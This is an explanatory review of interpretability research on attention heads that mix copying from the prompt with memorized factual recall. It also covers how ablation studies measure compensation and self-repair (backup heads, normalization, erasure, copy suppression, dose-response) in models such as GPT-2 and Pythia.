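If a researcher acted on both labels by removing both heads, the model would also guess at random, because nothing would be left to recall Warsaw. Removing either head alone helps the memorized answer, but removing the second undoes the benefit of removing the first. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Gemma, where removing ten individually helpful components worked less well than removing three. They use this argument to support an intervention that runs the model twice.

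### Whether training would produce such a head

Even if a set of weights solves both tasks, training may never find it. Li and colleagues therefore argue that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can reach this set in two steps, starting from matrices of zeros.

In the first step, the head attends equally to all positions, and only $W_{OV}$ changes. The update links every token in a prompt to that prompt's correct answer. Filler tokens occur with many different answers, so their links stay weak, whereas "Poland" always occurs with "Warsaw", and in induction prompts the repeated token is itself the answer. In the second step, $W_{KQ}$ changes so that the head attends more to positions whose vectors, multiplied by the new $W_{OV}$, point to the right answer. These positions hold the subject in factual prompts and the token after the earlier $q$ in induction prompts.

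The proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes the raw scores as weights. The exponentials in the conflict rule come from the softmax, so the two results apply to slightly different models. With linear attention, the rule would compare $C_1C_3$ with $C_2C_4$.

The proof also has a gap. A linear head whose $W_{KQ}$ is all zeros gives every position a weight of zero, so neither matrix would receive an update. Li and colleagues instead use a weight of $1/T$, which is what a softmax would give. Using a softmax throughout would probably repair the argument, because the second update would still rank the positions in the same order.

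Li and colleagues also assume that the first layer has already learned to copy the previous token. Their model largely follows the one in *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), whose simulations of a two-layer transformer did not need that assumption. In those simulations, the second layer's output matrix learned associations first, while attention was still nearly uniform, and the attention matrices learned afterward, which is the same order as in the two-step proof. But the associations memorized were which token usually follows another, not facts about a subject earlier in the prompt.

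The last simplification is that the token vectors barely overlap. The construction needs them to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost nothing in common, and the training proof needs them to be exactly orthogonal. Otherwise, reading one token would also trigger the entries for others. Real models don't meet this condition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the vectors of countries and their own cities in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Orthogonal vectors would have a similarity of 0. The proofs don't cover such overlap, but it would make the two jobs harder to separate, so it isn't an argument for single-purpose heads.

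### More heads and MLP layers

The model's design almost forces one head to do both jobs, because the second layer has only one head and there is no MLP layer to store the facts instead.

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained single attention layers with different numbers of heads to solve two numerical prediction problems at once from 40 examples in the prompt. The first problem depended on input variables 1 to 4 and the second on variables 3 to 6. For a single problem, the model did best with two heads, one that gave more weight to examples similar to the new input and another that gave more weight to dissimilar ones and subtracted the result.

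When the model had four heads, two specialized in one problem and two in the other. With three heads, the arrangement varied between training runs. In one run, a head served as the positive member of the pair for one problem and the negative member for the other. When the model had only one or two heads, they worked on both problems.

Mixing in this experiment therefore depended on a shortage of heads. A large language model has hundreds of heads or more, but it probably has many more patterns to learn, so it could plausibly be short of heads too. But both problems relied entirely on the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a model with enough heads would use separate ones for copying and recall.

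MLP layers could also separate the two jobs. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by one fixed generic token and otherwise by a target token that varied between sequences. The second MLP layer learned the generic token, and the second attention layer learned to find the target in the prompt. When the researchers removed that MLP layer, the model gave the target with a probability of about 0.98. In a version without MLPs, the attention layer's value matrix stored both kinds of information, as in the model of Li and colleagues.

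This weakens the case for mixed heads in real models, which do have MLPs, but the generic token is simpler to predict than a fact because it depends only on the last token, which an MLP can process without reading any other position. The last word of "The capital of Poland is" does not identify Warsaw, so a head still has to bring information from "Poland". Chen and colleagues group factual recall with reasoning from context for this reason. An MLP at the position of "Poland" could take over storing the answers that $C_4$ scales, but a head would still need something like the $C_2$ term to read them. It is still unclear whether that head would also copy "London".

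Other theoretical models store the facts in an MLP from the start. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) combines an induction head with an MLP that holds knowledge from pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and Lee (2026) start with a one-layer transformer whose MLP already stores subjects, relations and answers. They prove that fine-tuning teaches the attention layer to infer from examples in the prompt which relation to look up. Gradient descent can therefore also succeed when attention identifies the relation and the MLP supplies the answer, and the proof by Li and colleagues does not show which arrangement a large model would learn.

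### One job spread over several heads

Related toy models show the opposite case, in which several heads share one job. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic researchers describe training one-layer transformers on rules such as "if token 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if token 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". One head cannot implement both rules by reading token 0, because what it writes depends on the token it reads, not on the current token. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could therefore be misleading.

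They later became less sure of this interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, two heads are enough to implement many such rules. One reads the current token and predicts as if token 0 were present. The other cancels that prediction unless token 0 is present. Each head then has a clear role in an "if" statement, although trained models did not divide the work so neatly. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a study of a similar model, raises the more general objection that what looks like superposition may be an algorithm the researcher has not yet understood.

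In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers then built a case in which the right answer was known. They invented five attention features, each with its own attention pattern and output weights, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The model packed all five into the two heads in a regular geometric arrangement. This tended to happen only when most of the output weights were zero. The model also received the five attention patterns ready-made, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from the prompt.

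In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report moderate evidence that heads share work in a larger model, an 18-layer transformer. They approximated attention layers of the model with 100,000 learned features, each of which could draw on any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

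### Possible and learnable, but how common?

The propositions show that a single head can mix context and memory, and that training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. They give no estimate of how many heads in a large model mix the two.

Case studies do not provide one either. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviors. It links the two parts of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the parts of long words, and it links each line break to an earlier one. They also studied a head already known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. It does similar things in many other contexts, and their best guess is that it has a single general function. They chose heads that looked interesting rather than sampling at random, and they did not test either head on a conflict between the prompt and a memorized fact.

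## Ablation experiments that measure compensation

In the two-layer transformer that Li and colleagues analyzed, removing the first head made the second recall "Warsaw" instead of copying "London". When researchers remove a head from a trained language model, other components also change their output, often offsetting part of the removed head's effect. The size of this compensation matters for labels because one test of a clean label is whether ablating the head shifts the model's answer.

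### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first saw such compensation in a task about names rather than facts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, the logit of the correct name was 3.56 higher than that of the other name. They then looked for the circuit, the set of components that together perform the task. Three heads, which they called name movers, read the correct name and copy it to the last position. The answer comes entirely from the prompt, so these heads resemble context heads.

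To check whether they had overlooked similar heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The gap fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a direct effect on the answer, and the researchers called the eight strongest backup name movers. More generally, a backup head is one that contributes little until another head is ablated.

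In the unmodified model, four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favored the wrong name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct effect on it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the gap fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response supported the answer. But the backups' direct effect had grown by 1.11 when they were free to respond, about twice that drop, so other components probably compensated for the frozen backups.

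Some of the compensation in this circuit comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit but lower it less once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to these two heads. The same heads suppress the false answer in Ortu and colleagues' prompts. Removing a head that copies the false answer might therefore also weaken the suppression of that answer, which would hide part of the removed head's contribution.

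### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues found compensation during factual recall in a much larger model. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts without false statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They ablated one layer at a time at the last position, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the answer the model originally favored.

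One might expect a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of everything that operates after the ablated attention layer $m$:

$$\text{compensation}=\sum_{l>m}\Delta\text{DE}(\text{attention}_l)+\sum_{l\ge m}\Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l).$$

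Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at $m$ because each MLP layer follows the attention layer with the same number.

At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more to the answer's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The rest came from MLP layers. These layers normally lower the answer's logit, a behavior called erasure, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

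Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points to the logit of "baseball". When researchers remove this layer, a later attention layer adds 0.8 points more than before, and an MLP layer that had been subtracting 1 point subtracts only 0.4. Together these changes restore 1.4 of the 2 points, or 70%, but only the later attention layer replaces part of the lost contribution, because the MLP layer still lowers the logit, though by less than before.

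Whether attention or the MLPs compensate more depends on which layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in attention contributed more. By layer 22 of 32, the MLP response contributed more, and at layer 23 it accounted for almost all the compensation. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. This figure does not measure how much of the loss the model recovered.

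Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary. But McGrath and colleagues ablated only whole layers, each of which contains many heads. Ablating a whole layer could remove a head together with its backup, or disturb the model more than losing a single head would.

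### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Instead of prompts written for one task, they used ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for the Pythia models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Their definition of self-repair is

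$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where both changes are the value after the ablation minus the value before.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Its replacement output has almost none, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has restored 60% of the loss. The table adds three invented outcomes for the same head:

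| Outcome | Change in direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Partial repair (Rushing and Nanda's example) | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Overcorrection | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Further damage | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

In the third row, the model predicts the token better without the head. In the last row, later components perform worse because they depended on the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. If the four outcomes were equally common, the average self-repair would be 0.15, which does not match any of them.

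Real heads vary in much the same way. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of each model, and on average it was incomplete. They plotted repair on 5,000 individual tokens for two heads in Pythia-410M that the model repaired on average, 22.11 and 20.6. The amount of repair varied enormously between tokens, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect. Head 20.14 can have a substantial direct effect, but they found no clear relation between that effect and the change in the logit after ablation, so the model may have compensated almost completely for the loss of this head.

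This variation makes summary percentages unreliable. A head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, and dividing by such a small number gives extreme values. Rushing and Nanda therefore concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, so their averages don't describe a head's typical behavior.

They also saw backup name movers in GPT-2 small move names on more varied text without any ablation. A head is therefore a "backup" only on certain prompts, and the same problem applies to the labels "context head" and "memory head".

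Self-repair affects some heads more than others. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. If a model uses these heads to copy a false answer from the prompt, ablation might measure their importance fairly well. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a search will rarely miss them even if ablation considerably underestimates their importance. Components of borderline importance are easier to miss.

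These measurements do not establish what causes the compensation. The final normalization step and individual MLP neurons contribute to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is opposition that existed before the ablation.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A search that ablates one head at a time can miss a backup entirely. Gong and colleagues show why with a simple formula for a model's output:

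$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,b\big]\,w.$$

The vector $w$ is the push towards the correct answer, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. $q$ is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 after they are removed, and $b$ is defined the same way for the backup. When $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any $b$, so removing the backup changes nothing. But when $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $b$, so the push remains only if the backup is present.

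An irrelevant head does not appear in the formula. But while the main heads are present, ablating either an irrelevant head or the backup has no effect. Gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, are also zero for both heads.

Conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues propose, ablates each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once after removing them. The score for head $u$ is the growth in its effect,

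$$\text{score}(u)=E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-E(u\mid S\text{ present}),$$

where $S$ is the set of main heads and $E$ measures how strongly the ablation of $u$ changes the model's output. They tried it on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. After they set aside the three name movers, GPT-2 small had 141 candidate heads, eight of them known backups. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head.

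| How the method ranks heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.60 |
| Best attribution method on the unmodified model | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

Ranking by single ablations was thus only slightly better than chance. Removing the name movers first helped, but the third method still gave high ranks to heads that had already mattered before the removal. Subtracting each head's earlier effect eliminated most of these from the high ranks. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model's performance, the AUC was about 0.40.

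Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers, which favors a method that also removes the name movers. A ranking by which heads are active together reached an AUC of 0.93, close to conditional co-ablation's 0.94, but removing the heads it selected reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely. Because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, even an AUC of 0.94 left other heads near the top of the list. Average precision, which penalizes such errors more heavily, was 0.56 for conditional co-ablation and 0.10 for the best attribution method.

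Freezing the selected heads gives better evidence. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs. The gap between the names fell by another 0.90. When they held eight random heads instead, it fell by another 0.27, though those results varied widely.

The method worked less well outside this circuit. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues used it in eight other models to find heads missing from an incomplete circuit for repeating earlier text. It did better than random selection in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

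### Heads that one test calls redundant

A head can also look unimportant because the researcher measured the wrong behavior. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed heads that seemed unnecessary for ordinary language modeling, then checked whether the model could still recite its training data. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model was given the sequence's first 16, 32 or 50 tokens and reproduced the same number of following tokens exactly.

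They chose the heads by training an on/off switch for each one while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training favored switching heads off but penalized any rise in the model's prediction error on a collection of text. In GPT-2 XL, the switches trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.1 to 9.2, but the number of memorized 32-token continuations that the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473.

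The switches trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed 558 heads and reduced the number to 1,133. Pruning suppressed 44% to 94% of the memorized sequences across three models, both collections and all three lengths.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads, because removing different sets of heads had similar effects. However, sets of 729 and 558 heads out of 1,200 must share at least 87 heads, so the result does not rule out a common core.

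The random control supports their conclusion better. Removing 729 heads at random left only 330 memorized continuations. It also raised perplexity to 147. The model had become poor at predicting any text, so its failure to recite memorized passages is weak evidence of where they were stored.

Exact recitation is also fragile. A model that predicts each of 32 tokens correctly 95% of the time, independently, reproduces the whole sequence only 19% of the time, so a modest drop in accuracy at each token can cause a large fall in the count. Reciting a passage is also different from recalling a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

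Pruning did change how the remaining heads behaved. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more widely. On memorized text, the entropies of all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL added up to 1,528 before pruning. Afterward, the 471 surviving heads alone totaled 1,664, so they must have spread their attention more widely on average. This change did not preserve the memorized text and may have helped disrupt it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational.

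### Compensation for context heads and memory heads

A head can be important even if ablating it has little effect. If removing a candidate context head barely changes the gap between London and Warsaw, the head may contribute nothing, or it may contribute a lot and other components make up for its loss. Measuring the head's direct effect can distinguish these cases. But a head with a small direct effect could still be a backup for other heads, which researchers can detect only by removing those heads as well.

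No published experiment appears to have measured self-repair for heads labeled as context heads or memory heads on a knowledge conflict. The name-moving results may not apply here, because in a conflict the model has a second answer available. Suppose a context head adds 2 points to London's logit, and after its removal a later head adds 1 point more to Warsaw's logit than it did before. The gap between the two logits moves by 3 points, so the ablation effect is larger than the direct effect of 2 points. The second head in the transformer of Li and colleagues responds in this way.

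The closest test of context heads is an ablation of retrieval heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed these heads from six Pythia models that were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They removed enough heads from each model to eliminate a direct contribution of about 0.8 to the gap between the two names. They then repeated the removal while freezing the two heads that most clearly suppress copying and the heads whose responses had helped most. A negative number means that the gap grew.

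| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the gap | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing these heads did no harm on average, so a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless. The larger models recovered about a third to a half of the loss. Freezing the responding heads made the damage in these models considerably worse, so compensation still mattered. All six models were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training text cannot explain the contrast between the smaller and larger models.

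Yu and colleagues also used Pythia-1.4B, and changed most of its answers about capitals by reversing the output of a single memory head. Compensation evidently did not cancel the intervention, but they did not compare the head's direct and total effects, so the amount of self-repair is unknown.

"Retrieval head" is a broad category in the Gupta study, covering 98 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M. Both names also appear in the prompt, so the task doesn't test whether the model answers from the prompt or from a stored fact.

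When a model has to copy exact text, compensation can fail completely even if other heads start attending to the right token. Lin and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads that were active at each token while Llama 3.1 8B was copying a hidden string. Other heads then began to attend to the right token. Once at least five heads were disabled, about five to seven of the newly active ones were among the 20 heads with the highest average retrieval scores. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled.

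The nearest evidence for memory heads comes from models that process images as well as text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines conflicts between what a picture shows and what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, among the cases where ablating 21 heads that promote the memorized answer together changed the prediction, no single head's ablation was enough to change it in 85.5%. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

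Self-repair is not needed to explain the cases that no single ablation could change, which the paper describes as compensated. If the memorized answer leads by 3 points and 21 heads each add 0.3 points to that lead, removing one head leaves a lead of 2.7 points. Removing all 21 puts the other answer ahead by 3.3 points, even if no other component responds. To distinguish such distributed contributions from self-repair, researchers would have to measure whether the remaining heads' direct effects change after the first head is removed.

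## Explanations of why other components compensate

When researchers remove a head and later components offset part of the loss, those components may be reacting to the damage, or they may be doing what they always do with a changed input. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which one component adds $x$ to the output and a later component adds $f$:

$$y=x+f.$$

Suppose an earlier component outputs $x$ and a later one outputs $f$. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the later component cancels the earlier one, and their combined output is zero whether or not the earlier one is present. If $f$ is instead zero while the earlier component works normally, and equals that component's normal output when it fails, then removing the earlier component also leaves the combined output unchanged, but because the later one acts as a backup.

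Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged both when another component cancels its effect and when a backup replaces it. Under cancellation, this result is accurate, because the component never affected the output, however large its direct effect. The result is misleading if there is a backup, because the component supplied the whole output before it was ablated. A context head with a large direct effect and a small total effect could be in either situation.

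It is also unclear why training would produce models that compensate for a lost head, since they never lose one in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor robustness. In most other explanations, compensation is a side effect, so this question does not arise.

### Normalization

The simplest explanation is that removing a head changes how the model scales the residual stream, which involves no later head or neuron. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Researchers calculate direct effects with $S$ fixed, but removing a head changes it. If the removal shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

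Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head whose output goes straight to the end of the network:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, slightly enlarged by the same factor. If a token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the boost is 0.20 and the loss is 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

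Removing a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to shrink the stream, because the head's output usually points in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. Like their other averages, this one covers only the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects. They also capped the share restored on each token at 0 and 100%. Because normalization often restored more than the head had contributed, they note that the 30% could also mean that normalization fully compensated on about 30% of tokens. They treat the number as a sign that the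 mechanism exists and matters, not as a precise measurement.

For context heads and memory heads, it matters a lot whether we measure the effect on one answer's logit or on the gap between two answers' logits. Normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it multiplies the gap by that factor too. If London has a logit of 10 and Warsaw has 9, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.20 to London's logit but only 0.02 to its lead over Warsaw. Normalization can therefore hide much of a head's effect on one answer's logit but very little of its effect on the gap between two answers with similar logits.

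Gupta and colleagues measured a gap of this kind, between two names, and found that normalization played a modest role. After they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the gap. Heads that suppress copying accounted for 0.32 points, and all other heads and MLP layers together accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Normalization never contributed more than 0.21 points, and its contribution turned slightly negative once they removed more than about 140 heads.

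### Erasure by later neurons

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers also occurs in single neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron that depends on the head adds $-0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. When the head is removed, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only $0.3x$ although the head's direct effect was $x$, and the researcher records the $0.7x$ difference as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

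The neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, so the total effect of $0.3x$ is a fair measure of the head's net effect in the intact model. The direct effect overstates it.

To find such neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On each of the tokens where that layer compensated most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, as erasure predicts. The layer as a whole had almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's negative effect.

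A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a final layer also changed slightly, and their changes largely canceled out, so erasure by a few neurons is only part of what an MLP layer does after an ablation.

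### Copy suppression

Attention heads can do something similar. *Copy Suppression* explains head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that push down the false answer in Ortu and colleagues' prompts, as a process in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the prompt. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
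3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head reads the token by itself, that token is among the ten whose predictions it lowers most. The head's attention scores also favor the token the model is predicting, for 96% of the vocabulary. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except these two behaviors, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text remained.

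Head 10.7 therefore compensates for the removal of other heads without detecting that removal. If somebody removes the heads that copy a name, the model predicts the name less strongly, so head 10.7 attends to the name less and suppresses it less.

This kind of compensation is limited, because a head can't withdraw more suppression than it normally applies. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues found that smaller Pythia models recovered much better than larger ones. In Pythia-410M, two suppressing heads normally reduce the gap between the names by about 1.1 points, a quarter of its size. In Pythia-12B, the suppressing heads reduce it by only 0.2 points, or 5%. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models at a loss of 0.5 points, weaker suppression left 27% of the loss uncompensated in the smaller model and nearly 90% in the larger one.

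One proposed explanation is that smaller models overshoot. In the four smallest models, the gap between the names peaks at an intermediate layer and then falls, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the output. Later suppression may correct the overshoot. During training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### Several heads for one task

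Copy suppression doesn't explain the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which raise the correct name's logit after an ablation instead of lowering it less. Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer updates the residual stream to improve the model's answer. Several heads can perform the same task. The first to do so also writes a signal that the task is done, and later heads that read the signal don't repeat it. Ablating the first head also removes the signal, so a later head performs the task.

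Three observations support this:

- Some heads respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added more. Other heads did the reverse and became stronger.
- The backups can do the main heads' job. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to move names too.
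- *Copy Suppression* finds, from the weights, that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. For most backups, removing the name's own direction from the name movers' output changed little, so the signal must lie mainly in other directions.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Other components don't appear to compensate for induction heads, and some circuits depend on a sequence of specialized steps that later layers couldn't easily repeat. Gupta and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by hiding the retrieval heads' output from only the backup heads. If a "done" signal directly from the retrieval heads normally kept the backups inactive, this should have activated them. But their average contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, and rose only after a full ablation of the retrieval heads. In that circuit, any such signal must pass through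 other components.

The backups are also partly active before the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 in GPT-2 small, a known backup, already placed 29% of its attention on the correct name in the intact model. Its direct contribution to the gap was 0.07 points and rose to 0.21 after they removed the name movers.

### Ablation as a dose

A single deletion can't show whether a component switches on after damage or responds gradually, because it gives only one point of comparison. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed a component's activation in steps. They prompted a model to judge whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the stated fact. A pair could be "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "The capital of Poland is London". The model judges both from what it learned in training, so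 these prompts don't test a conflict between an answer in the context and a memorized one.

In each of four models, they first identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones. Giving the core the activation from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's ability to tell the two apart. They then set the core's activation to a chosen value $v$ and expressed it as a dose:

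$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. The dose $\lambda$ is always $+1$ at the statement's normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and $-1$ at the partner's activation. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then on the true statement, activations of 6, 4 and 2 are doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$.

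At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. A positive contribution $E$ supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that it follows a straight line:

$$E=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

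The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about which statement is true, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted values are about −0.20 and −0.65:

| Dose on the core | Neuron's fitted contribution to the correct verdict |
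|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.85 |
| 0 (midpoint) | −0.20 |
| −1 (opposite statement) | +0.45 |

The intermediate dose shows that the neuron changes steadily, starting from the intact model. If a researcher tested only the last dose, the neuron would look like a backup that had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

They tested 81 later directions, most of them single MLP neurons and the rest narrow parts of attention heads or MLP layers. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the responses at +½ and −½, depending on the model.

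But the test for the 68 checked only for a nonzero slope, so it did not show that the responses were linear. A quadratic curve predicted the half doses considerably better than the line did, although the curvature was small. Beyond −1, the responses leveled off and the law no longer held. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other components.

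They repeated the experiment on the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, where the components are whole heads. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and the same sentence with the two names exchanged as the partner. Ten known heads lie in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two others barely responded. The last, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7.

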